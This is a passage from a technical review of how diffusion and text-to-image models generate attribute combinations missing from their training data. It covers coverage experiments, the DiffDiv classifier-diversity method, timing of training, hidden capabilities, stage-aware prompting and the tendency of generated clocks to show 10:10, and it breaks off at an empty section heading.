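In the closest test, Sethi and colleagues trained models on 16 combinations of four shapes and 16 colours. Every colour had to appear at least once, so each appeared with exactly one shape. A classifier trained to recognise shapes from this data could rely entirely on colour. The data also form four groups, one per shape, with no colours in common, so the missing combinations would be undetermined even if the effects of shape and colour were additive. Yet the models drew 59.1% of the missing combinations correctly, with little difference between runs. Something in the network or its training must have favoured the intended solution, which is evidence against the circularity argument's third premise, that a generator reproduces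 only the combinations it saw.

Full correlation is harder than this, because each shape in that setting still appeared in about four colours. The model could learn what the colour label controls from examples of the same shape in different colours. When each shape has only one colour, the training data contains no such examples.

Uselis and colleagues did test full correlation, though with classifiers and only three values for each attribute. Accuracy was 60% to 80% lower on unseen combinations than on seen ones, even with four times as much training data. This is consistent with the argument that more data of the same kind doesn't resolve the ambiguity, although a classifier's errors don't show what a generator would draw.

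### From rendered shapes to photographs

Sethi and colleagues leave open whether their findings hold for natural images. They repeated some experiments with textured backgrounds and at higher resolution, but only for single attributes, not for combinations. They also gave their models exact numbers as labels. When they replaced the numbers with sentences processed by CLIP, accuracy on intermediate sizes fell from 96.8% to 13.3%, so a system that works from text prompts may do worse than their main results suggest. Jeong and colleagues' experiment with objects used images closer to photographs, and coverage mattered there too, but the images were rendered scenes with only ten kinds of object.

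Collections of photographs have far more attributes and cover a much smaller share of the possible combinations. Uselis and colleagues examined LAION-400M, a set of 400 million captioned pictures from the web, and found that most pairings of nouns and adjectives in their sample never occurred. Pairs such as "melted apple" and "tiny seat" were rare or missing. Large pretrained vision models nevertheless recognised unseen combinations better than networks trained from scratch. Their internal representations were partly additive, and they too improved when the classifiers built on top of them were trained on more combinations.

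Broadly trained models also still struggle with some single attributes. Jeong and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 3 on two tasks, placing objects relative to each other and counting them, using about 1,500 captioned pictures for each. Training loss fell on both tasks, but the model got better at placement and worse at counting. Sethi and colleagues asked eight pretrained text-to-image models for simple red shapes. None followed the requested size better than chance, and the best at counting drew the requested number of objects 58% of the time.

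The coverage percentages from rendered shapes are unlikely to carry over directly to other images. Gaudi and colleagues' ordinary diffusion model almost never drew smiling men correctly, although that was the only one of the four combinations missing from its training data. The same 75% coverage was enough for perfect or nearly perfect results with most of Sethi and colleagues' attribute pairs. In Gaudi and colleagues' data, all the smiling people were women and all the men were unsmiling, so each requested value appeared with only one partner. The number of partners may therefore predict success better than coverage does, but it can't be the whole explanation. Farid and colleagues' diffusion model drew nearly all unseen combinations of simple flat shapes correctly, although the values it had to combine had just as few partners.

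## When new combinations appear during training

The experiments on coverage mostly tested models at the end of training. But the combinations that a diffusion model produces change as it trains, so a model stopped at the right point may produce some that the finished model doesn't. Two lines of research seem to disagree about when new combinations appear. In one, they appear early and then vanish, while in the other they appear only after long training.

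### Generators trained on fully correlated data

Scimeca and colleagues tested full correlation directly, as part of a method called DiffDiv. They prepared three sets of pictures in which each value of one attribute always appeared with the same value of every other attribute.

| Pictures | Attributes | Values of each | Combinations seen | Training pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ColorDSprites (simple coloured shapes) | Colour, orientation, scale, shape | 3 | 3 of 81 | 34,998 |
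| UTKFace (photographs of faces) | Ethnicity, gender, age | 2 | 2 of 8 | 1,634 |
| CelebA (photographs of celebrities) | Pale skin, oval face | 2 | 2 of 4 | 2,914 |

Some of these values are ranges, such as an age bracket, and an attribute can still vary within its range. The correlation is therefore complete between groups but not within them.

The researchers trained a diffusion model on each set, without labels, for up to 1,200 epochs (passes through the data). They drew about 100,000 samples from versions of the model saved at different points in training and didn't filter or edit them. Some samples had combinations that were missing from the training pictures, such as hearts in a new colour, girls, and oval faces without pale skin.

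For the coloured shapes, a classifier trained on all 81 combinations counted how many samples were new. Scimeca and colleagues distinguish three intervals:

- In the *burn-in* interval, many samples count as new combinations, but the pictures are poor.
- In the *originative* interval, there are fewer new combinations, but the pictures look much more like the training data.
- In the *exact* interval, the model matches the training data almost perfectly and has nearly stopped producing new combinations.

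The high count of new combinations during burn-in means little. If the classifier guessed a shapeless picture's attributes at random, 78 of the 81 possible answers (96%) would count as new.

The useful interval ran from about 10 to 100 epochs for the coloured shapes, 450 to 800 for UTKFace and 1,000 to 1,200 for CelebA. Because the datasets differ in size, these intervals are closer when measured by the number of pictures processed. By the end of its interval, each model had processed between 1.3 and 3.5 million pictures, counting repeats. The CelebA interval ends where training ended, so nobody knows whether the new combinations would have disappeared later. The researchers counted new combinations only for the shapes, and inferred the intervals for faces from the behaviour of classifiers trained on the samples.

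Even so, the result contradicts the circularity argument's third premise, that a generator reproduces only the combinations in its training data. A perfect fit would give missing combinations zero probability, so these pictures are errors that further training removes. Kocaoglu and colleagues had noticed something similar with their GAN, which could generate images of women with mustaches if they didn't train it for very long.

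*How Compositional Generalization and Creativity Improve as Diffusion Models are Trained* (2025) offers a possible reason for such errors. In experiments on artificial data with grammar-like rules, diffusion models learned the local rules first and the larger-scale ones later. A partly trained model therefore produces samples that are coherent in each small region but not as a whole. By analogy, a model might learn to draw hearts and to fill shapes with an even colour before it learns that hearts come in only one colour. Scimeca and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

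### One hundred classifiers that disagree

The purpose of DiffDiv is to train classifiers that don't all rely on the same proxy. The researchers trained 100 classifiers together on the correlated pictures, with a loss that has two parts:

L = L_class + γ L_div

L_class rewards correct answers on the training pictures. L_div, weighted by γ, rewards disagreement among the classifiers on 3,000 samples from the diffusion model. Colour and shape indicate the same answer in the training pictures, but a generated picture can have the colour of one class and the shape of another. A classifier that uses colour then disagrees with one that uses shape. Rewarding disagreement therefore encourages some classifiers to switch to a different attribute, and the generated pictures don't need labels.

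Without the second part, all 100 classifiers relied on colour for the shapes, ethnicity for UTKFace and pale skin for CelebA. Scimeca and colleagues tried five measures of disagreement and compared generated samples with real decorrelated pictures. The table gives the results for UTKFace. A classifier "left the shortcut" if it tracked gender or age better than ethnicity on test pictures with uncorrelated attributes. Accuracy is the average on new pictures with the original correlation.

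| Measure of disagreement | Left the shortcut, real pictures | Left the shortcut, generated pictures | Accuracy, real pictures | Accuracy, generated pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 92.0% | 92.0% |
| Cross-entropy | 29% | 6% | 86.5% | 83.6% |
| Mutual information | 6% | 2% | 85.9% | 82.6% |
| KL divergence | 24% | 6% | 81.8% | 83.7% |
| L1 distance | 38% | 23% | 84.7% | 81.6% |
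| L2 distance | 37% | 17% | 79.8% | 75.7% |

The researchers describe generated samples as on par with real decorrelated data. This is fair for their diversity scores, which measure how much the classifiers' outputs differ and were almost always within 5% of the scores with real pictures. It is also roughly right for the share of classifiers that moved away from the shortcut on two of the three datasets. At best, 11% moved away from colour with generated shapes and 16% with real ones, compared with 9% and 14% on CelebA. On UTKFace, however, real pictures moved more classifiers away from ethnicity under all five measures, with an average of 27% against 11% for generated pictures. The diversity scores can be similar despite this gap because classifiers can disagree a great deal while most of them still rely on the shortcut.

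*Leveraging Diffusion Disentangled Representations to Mitigate Shortcuts in Underspecified Visual Tasks* (Scimeca, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, gives better support for parity on UTKFace. Up to 46% of classifiers left the shortcut with generated samples, and up to 41% with real pictures. But the ensemble that reached 46% had an average accuracy of 58.8%, and guessing between the two classes would score 50%. A classifier that is barely better than chance can count as tracking age because it is slightly less accurate for ethnicity. In the later version, accuracy stayed much higher and the apparent parity disappeared.

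Classifiers that stopped relying on the shortcut also didn't necessarily learn another attribute well. In the later version, training for disagreement raised the classifiers' average accuracy on the neglected attributes by between 0.5 and 8.2 percentage points, depending on the dataset and the measure. The generated pictures thus contained some usable information about which attributes can vary independently, but the classifiers failed to use much of it.

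### Choosing when to stop

A user of the method has to find the originative interval first. For the shapes, Scimeca and colleagues found it with a classifier trained on all 81 combinations, but a user would not have that data.

The loss on held-out pictures, which is usually used to decide when to stop training, is a poor guide here because those pictures have the same correlation as the training set. The loss can keep improving while the new combinations disappear. It can also miss other changes. *Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes pairs of models trained on separate sets of celebrity photographs. The two models' outputs began to diverge, each becoming more like its own training pictures, before the held-out loss rose. Jeong and colleagues found that models trained on 10,000 pictures peaked early at drawing the right number of objects and then got worse, although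 the training loss continued to fall.

As a substitute, the supplement to the DiffDiv study proposes training an ensemble on samples from each saved version of the generator, then choosing the version that makes the classifiers most diverse with the least loss of accuracy. The reasoning is that very early samples are too unlike real pictures to affect how classifiers treat real ones, while very late samples contain no conflicts between attributes, so classifiers can disagree on them only by making mistakes. On the coloured shapes, this criterion selected about the same interval as the count of new combinations. Broad ranges of epochs also gave similar diversity, so the choice needn't be exact.

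The procedure takes a lot of computation because each candidate version needs its own 100 classifiers. The researchers also chose γ by training ensembles on real decorrelated pictures and testing them on others, so their results don't show how well the procedure would work for someone without such pictures.

A person who only wants an example to ask about can take the easier option of saving many versions of the generator and looking at some samples from each.

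Using more training pictures may not lengthen the interval in which new combinations appear. *Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (2025) reports that with a larger training set, a diffusion model starts copying individual pictures later, which leaves more time to produce new ones. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) reports that the copying starts with the most typical examples. But a model can learn that hearts are always one colour without copying any particular heart, and more pictures with the same correlation give it more evidence of that rule.

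### Training with one or more combinations missing

The order of events reverses when the generator receives labels and the data are only partially correlated. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models on pictures of simple objects that varied in shape, colour and size. The training set contained one base combination and the three that differ from it in one attribute. The model learned these four combinations first. It began to draw combinations one change away from the training set around the 20th epoch, and the combination two changes away around the 40th.

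The last combination seemed to appear suddenly. Okawa and colleagues explain this as a multiplicative effect, because a picture is correct only if all its attributes are. If a model gets each of three attributes right half the time, independently, 12.5% of its pictures are correct. If it gets each right 90% of the time, about 73% are. In their experiment, colour was the last attribute to improve, which delayed correct pictures even after the other attributes had improved.

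In *Principled Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Simplicity* (2025), a diffusion model trained on the same pattern of four combinations out of eight also drew the four missing ones correctly. The pictures showed circles that varied in size, colour and background, and the training set had 50,000 examples of each of its four combinations. Farid and colleagues' results with the same pattern are consistent with this.

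The choice of the four training combinations matters, however. Okawa and colleagues also trained a model on large red circles, large red triangles, large blue circles and small blue triangles. These four would determine every other combination if the effects of the attributes were additive, but the only small objects were triangles, and the model drew small triangles when asked for small circles. Fine-tuning it on a further combination didn't fix this. When the researchers fine-tuned it on small circles, it lost some of what it had learned about other combinations. A decorrelated example may therefore be less useful to a generator if it is added after training than if it is included from the start.

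### Copying first, then turning

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, followed a single missing combination in more detail. They trained diffusion models on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, with 2,048 pictures of each, then asked for small blue circles. Numerical labels specified size and colour. At intervals during training, a classifier measured how small and how blue the generated circles were. The measurements trace a path through a square with one combination at each corner.

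At first the model drew something close to one of the combinations it had seen, which Park and colleagues call *concept memorization*. Then its path turned sharply toward small blue circles. Which combination came first depended on the data. The model drew large blue circles if red and blue were very different and the sizes were similar, and small red ones if the sizes were very different and the colours similar.

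Park and colleagues explain this with the *concept signal*, which measures how much a picture changes when one attribute changes. If G(z) is the picture that results from attribute values z, the signal for attribute i is

σ_i = |∂G(z) / ∂z_i|

An attribute with a stronger signal affects the denoising error more, so learning it early reduces that error more. In the experiments, raising the contrast between colours made the model learn colour sooner, and raising the contrast between sizes did the same for size.

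Yang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Swing-by Dynamics in Concept Learning and Compositional Generalization*, derive this behaviour in a much simpler setting. A network learns to reproduce the point it receives as input. The training points form s clusters, each along its own axis at distance μ_k from the origin with spread σ_k (here a spread, not a concept signal). The test point combines the distances along all the axes. For a network with a single linear layer and small starting weights, the output along axis k after training time t is approximately

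(1 − e^(−a_k t)) μ_k, where a_k = σ_k² + μ_k² / s

Suppose the training data has two clusters, at (1, 0) and (0, 2), each with a spread of 0.05. Then a is about 0.5 for the first axis and 2 for the second. At t = 1, the output has covered about 40% of the distance along the first axis and 87% along the second. This puts it at (0.40, 1.73), closer to the training cluster at (0, 2) than to the correct answer at (1, 2). By t = 5, it has covered 92% of the distance along the first axis and almost 100% along the second. The network seems to copy a training example at t = 1 only because it learns the two attributes at different speeds.

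Yang and colleagues found that in networks with more layers, the output may head toward the right answer, bend back toward the cluster with the strongest signal, and then return. The early improvement comes from connections between the axes that happen to push the output the right way, and training later removes them. The researchers call this an "illusion of generalizing". They saw the same bend in a diffusion model trained on three of four combinations of size and colour, where the error on the missing combination fell, rose and fell again. A labelled model that briefly succeeds early in training may therefore get worse for a while before it improves again.

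### Combinations that the plain request doesn't produce

Park and colleagues suspected that the model could already draw the missing combination at the sharp turn, before an ordinary request would produce it. They took saved versions of five training runs and asked for small blue circles in three ways:

- They used the plain label.
- They *overprompted*, which means that they exaggerated the colour label. For example, they replaced the usual blue, with red, green and blue values of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6, by values up to 0.05, 0.05 and 0.95.
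- They changed the network's internal representation h of the label, by strengthening its "blue" component and weakening its "large" component:

h′ = h + α h_blue − β h_large

With the plain label, some runs reached nearly 100% accuracy after about 8,000 training steps, and others never did. The other two methods worked in all five runs from about 6,000 steps. Before then, neither worked, however strongly the researchers applied them. Classifier-free guidance, the usual way to exaggerate labels in diffusion models, also helped only after that point.

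Park and colleagues conclude that the network first learns to vary size and colour separately, and later learns to connect the labels to that ability. To test this, they took the part of the network that processes labels from the end of training and put it into earlier versions of the network. In some runs, the earlier versions could then draw small blue circles at about the same point in training as with the other methods. In other runs they couldn't, so the explanation is incomplete.

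Each accuracy figure for overprompting is the best of five settings, and the internal changes had 16 possible settings. Someone has to recognise the right picture to know which setting worked. A person looking for a blue square can do this with little difficulty, but choosing the best setting this way would bias an automatic comparison in favour of these methods.

The researchers repeated the experiment on celebrity photographs. In one version, the training data contained men with and without hats but only women without hats. After two million steps, a plain request for women with hats still mostly produced women without them. Changing the model's internal representation produced women with hats, and the accuracy of this method began to rise after about 500,000 steps. The model had therefore learned to draw the missing combination, but a user who relied on plain requests would have concluded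 that it couldn't.

In the other version, smiling women were missing. According to the study's main text, the model learned to generalize, but according to its appendix, the model didn't fully generalize within two million steps and remained biased toward the training combinations. The appendix's account is closer to what Gaudi and colleagues found when smiling men were missing.

Wang and colleagues later reached a similar conclusion. They take their method of combining probability peaks as evidence that trained diffusion models already encode unseen combinations. But they started from a picture of the combination they wanted. Park and colleagues' methods need only labels, so they are more relevant to someone without such a picture.

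Both kinds of evidence come from partially correlated data. In Park and colleagues' training set, large circles came in both colours, so the network could learn a separate "blue" component. If every blue object were a circle and every circle were blue, "blue" and "circle" might share one internal component, which would make it impossible to strengthen one while weakening the other.

Jeong and colleagues also object that the successes of Okawa, Park and Yang and their colleagues involve single objects with continuous attributes, such as colour values, which densely cover the possible combinations. Park and colleagues' "red" circles, for example, came in slightly different reds and sizes, so the training data included small changes in each attribute separately. Jeong and colleagues' own models, which used distinct labels and scenes with several objects, were less successful.

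### Hiding part of the label

Incomplete labels can also keep a model from learning that two attributes are separate. Park and colleagues trained models on pictures of red circles, blue circles and red triangles. They removed the word "red" from the labels of some of the red triangles, without changing the pictures, and then asked for a blue triangle. With complete labels, the model drew a blue triangle. As they removed the word more often, the triangle became purple, and when they removed it every time, the triangle was red.

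They describe the drift with a simple model. Let z₁ be how blue the picture is and z₂ how triangular, each between 0 and 1, and let α be the percentage of red triangles with a hidden colour. Training moves the output toward the minimum of

L = ((1 − sα) − z₁)² + (1 − z₂)²

With s = 0.01, the minimum is at z₁ = 1 − α/100 and z₂ = 1. If half of the labels omit the colour, the model's target is a triangle halfway between red and blue, and if all of them omit it, the model learns "triangle" to mean "red triangle".

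Masking the colour in the labels also slowed learning. With half of the labels masked, three of five runs still failed on the plain request after 2,000 steps, while overprompting reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000. Incomplete labels seem to affect the connection between label and picture more than the model's ability to draw the picture. Farid and colleagues' models had also drifted back to familiar combinations when some training labels left out attributes, but nobody tried overprompting on those models.

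### Which attribute wins a conflict

If the attributes are fully correlated in the training data and a request breaks that correlation, a model that has only learned the familiar combinations has to follow one attribute and ignore the other. Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, measured which attribute models follow. They trained video diffusion models on videos of simple objects moving at constant speed. The models generated the rest of each video from its first three frames.

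In one experiment, all training videos showed either red balls or blue squares. The researchers then gave the model three opening frames of a blue ball, and the ball turned into a blue square. A red square likewise turned into a red ball. The model kept the colour and changed the shape in all 1,400 test cases.

Other pairs gave a consistent order of priority: colour, then size, then velocity, then shape. For instance, after training on small red balls and large blue ones, the model kept the colour and changed the size in all 202 test cases. However, Kang and colleagues report that in a separate test colour and size could recombine to some degree, as could velocity and size, so the order describes the results above and isn't a fixed law.

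The concept signal accounts for part of this order. Recolouring an object changes every pixel in it. Doubling a ball's diameter adds pixels equal to three quarters of the larger ball's area. Replacing a square with a ball that just fits inside it changes only the corners, about 21% of the square. Velocity is harder to compare because it affects the object's position in each frame.

The classifiers in the DiffDiv experiments followed much the same order. They all used colour when they weren't rewarded for disagreeing. When the reward was added, most of those that didn't use colour used scale, and very few used shape. Gender also seems to have a stronger signal than a hat or a smile in photographs of faces, which would explain why Park and colleagues' models produced women without hats but not men with hats. But the preference depends on the data as well as the attribute. Langosco and colleagues'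 maze agents followed colour over shape, while Brown and Young's usually followed shape over colour.

This gives a rough way to predict which decorrelated examples will be hard to obtain. If the training pictures show red squares and blue circles, with shape as the concept and colour as the proxy, a model asked for a blue square will probably get the colour right and the shape wrong. Reducing the contrast between the colours in the training pictures might help, since Park and colleagues changed which attribute their models learned first by doing this. But their data was only partially correlated, and with full correlation the change might only affect which attribute the model gets right.

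### Stop early or train longer

Scimeca and colleagues' results suggest stopping training early, while Okawa, Park and their colleagues recommend training longer. Two differences between the experiments explain most of the disagreement.

| Experiment | What guided the generator | Correlation | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scimeca and colleagues | Nothing | Full | New combinations, at first in poor pictures | Almost no new combinations (coloured shapes) |
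| Park and colleagues | Labels | One of four combinations missing | Close to a familiar combination | Often the missing combination |
| Kang and colleagues | First frames of a video | Full | Not reported | Familiar combinations |

The first difference is that only the labelled generator is asked for a specific combination. Training penalizes new combinations only in the generator without labels. In the labelled one, further training affects the response to "small blue" indirectly, by improving how the network handles "small" and "blue" in other combinations.

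The second is whether the data allow that indirect improvement. With three of the four combinations, the data show each attribute changing while the other stays fixed, and with longer training the model can learn to control the two separately. In fully correlated data the attributes always change together, which is consistent with Kang and colleagues' models returning to familiar combinations.

None of these studies checks a labelled generator throughout training on fully correlated data, though this case matters for disambiguating goals. Such a generator might mix attributes early on, before learning that they go together, as Scimeca and colleagues found. Or the labels might pull it toward the familiar combinations from the start, as they did in Park and colleagues' experiments.

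Until someone tests this, the best-supported approach depends on the data. If the concept and the proxy are fully correlated, sampling an unlabelled generator at many points in training has produced some decorrelated examples. The user can't choose which combinations appear, but can pick out the useful ones afterwards. If only one combination is missing, it makes more sense to train a labelled generator for longer, and to try exaggerated labels and internal changes before concluding that it can't produce that combination.

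## Large text-to-image models and unusual combinations

Most people who want a picture of a blue square will use a large text-to-image model, trained on captioned pictures from across the web, rather than train their own generator. This is the main way to avoid the circularity argument, because it makes premise 2 false. The model's training data include much more than the correlated data. They may include the missing combination itself. If not, they may include enough related combinations for the model to recombine their parts. For example, a model trained without pictures of polar bears in deserts has still been trained on pictures of other animals in deserts and of polar bears in zoos.

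Gaudi and colleagues found that a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion drew smiling men far more reliably than a model trained only on celebrity photographs that included no smiling men. This suggests that broad training can help a lot, but the two models also differ in size and design, so training may not explain the whole gap.

Large web collections still contain correlations. They will usually include counterexamples to a correlation that arose from how someone assembled a small dataset, but they will probably share one that comes from the world or from photographers' common habits. The ability to recombine features therefore still matters at this scale, especially since Uselis and colleagues found that many pairings are missing even from large web collections.

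### Horses riding astronauts

Early text-to-image models could draw an astronaut riding a horse but not a horse riding an astronaut. In *Training Priors Predict Text-To-Image Model Performance*, Lovering and Pavlick (2023) examined whether training data explained such failures in Stable Diffusion 2.1. They searched about 1.4 billion of its training captions and found triads of subject, verb and object in about 10% of them. They then chose 769 triads that an artist could draw, including reversed pairs such as "dog chasing ball" and "ball chasing dog". The model drew one picture for each triad, and five people rated how well it matched the request on a scale from 0 to 1.

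The table shows how the rating changed, on average, when a triad was ten times as common in the captions. The estimates control for how often each word appeared in other triads.

| Triads tested | Requested triad ten times as common | Reversed triad ten times as common |
|---|---|---|
| Reversed order never occurs | +0.31 | – |
| Both occur, requested order more common | +0.25 | −0.40 |
| Both occur, requested order less common | +0.14 | −0.11 (not significant) |
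| Requested order never occurs | – | −0.06 (not significant) |

Familiar triads clearly came out better. But the last two rows give little support to the popular explanation for the horse and the astronaut, that the common picture crowds out the rare one. The roles of single words mattered more. When the requested triad never occurred, the rating fell by 0.19 if the subject word appeared as an object ten times as often as it appeared as a subject in other captions. "Ball chasing a dog" seems to fail because balls rarely perform actions in captions, regardless of how often dogs do. This resembles the coverage results, where a value was easier to recombine if the model had seen it with several partners.

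Unseen triads had an average rating of 0.44, but in at least a quarter of the individual ratings, the rater agreed that the picture matched the request. When rare triads failed, the picture often showed only the subject or only the object. Such a picture can still be a decorrelated example, as with Jeong and colleagues' scenes of two objects.

The counts behind these estimates are rough. Only 36 of 100 hand-checked captions contained the triad that the software had reported. Lovering and Pavlick compensated by choosing common words, and their spot checks found no hidden examples of the unseen triads.

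Captions also mention things that the pictures don't show. *The Association Between Training Data and Text-to-Image Generation Capabilities* (2024) introduces the *training appearance ratio*, which is the number of training pictures that show certain things divided by the number of captions that mention them. For example, if 1,000 captions mention a spoon and a candle but only 300 pictures show both, the ratio is 0.3. The ratio correlated with success more strongly than existing measures of frequency. One possible reason is that training on such captions makes a model more likely to leave out some of what a prompt mentions.

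Both studies predate the current image models, and neither changed the training data to test the effect. Rare combinations may also be hard to generate for reasons other than their rarity.

### Contextual contradictions

A request can also fail because of a concept it doesn't mention. *Image Generation from Contextually Contradictory Prompts* (Huberman, Patashnik et al., 2025) defines a *contextual contradiction* as follows. A contextually contradicts B if the model associates A with C, and C is incompatible with B. For instance, a child can cry at Disneyland, but models associate Disneyland with happiness, which conflicts with crying. A request for a butterfly in a beehive often produces a butterfly on a flower for the same reason. C is the proxy here, and the request asks for A without C.

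Huberman and colleagues looked for these associations in the model's *attention*, the mechanism that determines how strongly each word of a prompt influences each region of the picture. In "a howling wolf", the word "howling" influenced the wolf's mouth but also a moon that the prompt hadn't mentioned. Likewise, "dragon" influenced flames. In "a woman writing with a dart", both "writing" and "dart" influenced the area around the hand, but "writing" had the stronger influence, and the woman still held a pen. These are single examples, so they illustrate the explanation but don't show how often it holds.

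The order in which an image forms makes the problem worse. At the start of sampling, noise hides small details more than large areas of light and dark, so the network's early predictions determine the layout and main colours, and later steps add detail. If a dark sky forms early, every later prediction starts from a night scene.

Huberman and colleagues demonstrate this with a prompt for a howling wolf and a flying bat at midday. The early steps produced a night sky with a moon, which the later steps couldn't remove despite the word "midday" in the prompt. The researchers then replaced the wolf and bat with a dog and a bird for the first few steps before switching to the original prompt. The scene stayed in daylight while the dog became a wolf and the bird became a bat.

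### Changing the prompt during denoising

*Stage-aware prompting*, the method that Huberman and colleagues built on this observation, needs no retraining:

1. A language model receives the request, instructions about what the image model settles at each stage, and 20 worked examples.
2. It writes a short explanation of the conflict.
3. It writes up to three prompts, ending with the full request, and chooses the steps at which to switch between them.
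4. The image model runs its usual 50 denoising steps, using each prompt in turn.

According to the instructions, the first few steps determine the background and main colours. Shape, pose and position are set by about step 6, identity and material by about step 10, and fine details after that. An early prompt therefore has to get the large structures right without introducing the conflict. The table lists some published examples, including one for a lion from the conference version by Huberman and colleagues.

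| Request | What the earlier prompts describe | Full request starts around |
|---|---|---|
| A lion doing a handstand | A man doing a handstand, then a man in a lion costume doing one | Step 7 |
| A dragon blowing water | A dragon blowing white smoke | Step 3 |
| A coin floating on water | A leaf floating on water | Step 4 |
| A polar bear in a desert | An empty desert | Step 2 |

A stand-in needs the right structure. When the early prompt for the wolf and bat used a rat in place of the bat, nothing in the layout was flying, and the final picture showed a sitting wolf with bat wings. Leaving the difficult object out at first is simpler, but the object may then have too little space. A snowman added to a desert at step 5 came out smaller than one added earlier.

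Huberman and colleagues tested the method with FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3, both released in 2024, on three sets of prompts. Whoops has 500 prompts that defy common sense, and Whoops-Hard is a subset of 100 difficult ones. ContraBench has 40 prompts designed to contain contextual contradictions. GPT-4o, which accepts images as input, rated each result from 1 to 5, and the researchers multiplied the average by 20.

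| Image model | Whoops | Whoops-Hard | ContraBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | 78.85 | 44.3 | 57.16 |
| FLUX.1 with stage-aware prompting | 85.10 | 62.13 | 66.16 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | 82.63 | 55.73 | 57.5 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 with stage-aware prompting | 85.87 | 64.40 | 65.33 |

The lowest possible score is 20, so these scores aren't success rates. On Whoops-Hard, the method raised FLUX.1's average rating from about 2.2 to 3.1. A rating of 3 means that the main subjects are present but important attributes or actions are missing or wrong, so many of the pictures still didn't match the prompt. In a study, 61 people judged the method's picture more accurate than FLUX.1's in 81% of comparisons.

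The exact switching points mattered little. Moving them one step in either direction left the Whoops-Hard score almost unchanged, at 62.06, and moving them up to two steps reduced it to 58.46.

### Knowledge from a language model

Stage-aware prompting works because the language model supplies facts about the world that the image model doesn't apply, such as that a gymnast and a bear can hold the same pose. This is an exception to premise 4 of the circularity argument, that nothing else informs the generator. The extra information enters through the prompts, and the image model's weights stay the same.

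The quality of that information affects the results. The Whoops-Hard score fell from 62.13 to 59.53 with a much smaller language model, Llama 3.1 8B. It was 48.0 without the worked examples and 46.46 without the written explanation, the latter hardly better than FLUX.1 alone. Huberman and colleagues attributed 63.3% of the remaining failures to a poor choice of stand-in and 3.3% to bad timing. The other 33.3% were scenes, such as a man jumping into an empty swimming pool, that the image model couldn't draw even with suitable prompts.

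The language model also has to predict which associations the image model has learned. This is easier when the user already suspects a particular proxy and can name it in the request. Like CoInD, the method can't reveal a proxy that nobody has thought of.

Huberman and colleagues noticed another association, between how odd a scene is and the style of the picture. FLUX.1 normally produces realistic pictures, but it often drew odd scenes, such as a kangaroo delivering mail on a bicycle, as cartoons, even when the prompt asked for a photograph. This is presumably because pictures of impossible things on the web are more often drawings than photographs.

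This replaces the old correlation with a new one. If all the ordinary examples are photographs and all the decorrelated ones are cartoons, a classifier can learn to treat cartoons differently instead of learning the concept. A person who rejects a cartoon may also be objecting to its style. The published samples made with stage-aware prompting look more realistic, but Huberman and colleagues didn't count how many cartoons remained.

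### Clocks that show ten past ten

Image models have improved greatly since 2024, but many still show some correlations. Advertisers usually set watches and clocks to 10:10, and generated clocks tend to show the same time. Cazzaniga (2026), in *It's Always 10:10*, tested 52 image models for this in October 2026. Each picture had to contain three clocks. When the prompt didn't mention a time, all three showed 10:10 in 67% of the pictures.

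Cazzaniga then asked 20 current models for clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20. Some prompts gave the times in digits, others described the hands' positions in words, and others added a simple drawing of the three dials to that description. A clock counted as correct if its minute hand was within five minutes of the right place and its hour hand was roughly right.

| Request | All three clocks correct | All three at 10:10 | Single clocks at 10:10 |
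|---|---|---|---|
| No time | – | 69% | 74% |
| Times in digits | 34% | 21% | 25% |
| Hand positions in words | 30% | 18% | 22% |
| Hand positions in words, with a drawing | 75% | 2% | 5% |

Results varied widely around the averages. OpenAI's GPT 2.5 Flare and Sunburst drew every requested time correctly from text alone, and three models from other developers came close. Flux.2 Pro, Flux.2 Max and MAI Image 2.5 set every clock to 10:10, whatever time the prompt specified. The correlation between clocks and 10:10 is therefore no longer a general limit of image models.

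MAI Image 2.5 went from no correct pictures to nine out of nine when it received the drawing. It could evidently draw the times, but the text alone didn't make it do so. This resembles the hidden capabilities that Park and colleagues found in small models. A drawing of the right dial already contains the missing combination, but a short program can make one, and the image model adds the realistic clock around it.

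A model that rarely defaults to 10:10 can still fail to draw the time requested. When Cazzaniga repeated the test on a second platform without requesting a time, only 2 of Ideogram 4.5's 54 clocks showed 10:10. But on the first platform, none of its nine pictures showed the correct time when the request gave it in digits.

A decorrelated example often doesn't require such control. If the concept is a clock and the proxy is the 10:10 position, any other readable time will do. When the prompt gave the time in digits, only 25% of the single clocks were set to 10:10, so up to three quarters may have been usable, though only 34% of the pictures were fully correct. Some of the rest had overlapping or unreadable hands. Even when the prompt gave no time, about a quarter of the clocks were not set to 10:10.

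Older models can also be trained to overcome this tendency. In *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding*, Güzelant, Sunagad and colleagues (2026) tested four models, from Stable Diffusion 2.1 to FLUX.1. Fewer than 1% of the clocks these models generated had both hands within 6 degrees (one minute for the minute hand) of the requested position. The researchers then trained a small addition to Stable Diffusion 2.1 that represents each hand's angle θ as the pair (sin θ, cos θ) and converts the pairs into extra "words" in the prompt. This encoding gives similar codes to angles just before and just after twelve o'clock.

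A program drew the training pictures, with clocks set to times around the whole dial, and another image model gave them realistic styles. Accuracy rose to between 63% and 78%, depending on who or what read the clocks. This shows that decorrelated training data helps, but not that a generator can produce the missing times without it, because the program supplied them.

A second task gives better evidence of recombination. Güzelant and colleagues trained the same kind of addition to draw a requested fraction of a round object, such as a third of a pizza. The original models were within 0.10 of the right fraction about 20% of the time, and the trained one was 89.5% of the time. It was nearly as accurate, at 88.8%, for kinds of object that weren't in the new training pictures. Training on pictures that break the usual pattern for some objects apparently lets a model break it for others too.

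A wine glass filled to the brim is another well-known case. Photographs seldom show one, and Cazzaniga notes that written instructions sometimes fail to change such defaults. Clocks are easier to study because each time has one correct set of angles for the hands.

### The hardest unusual requests

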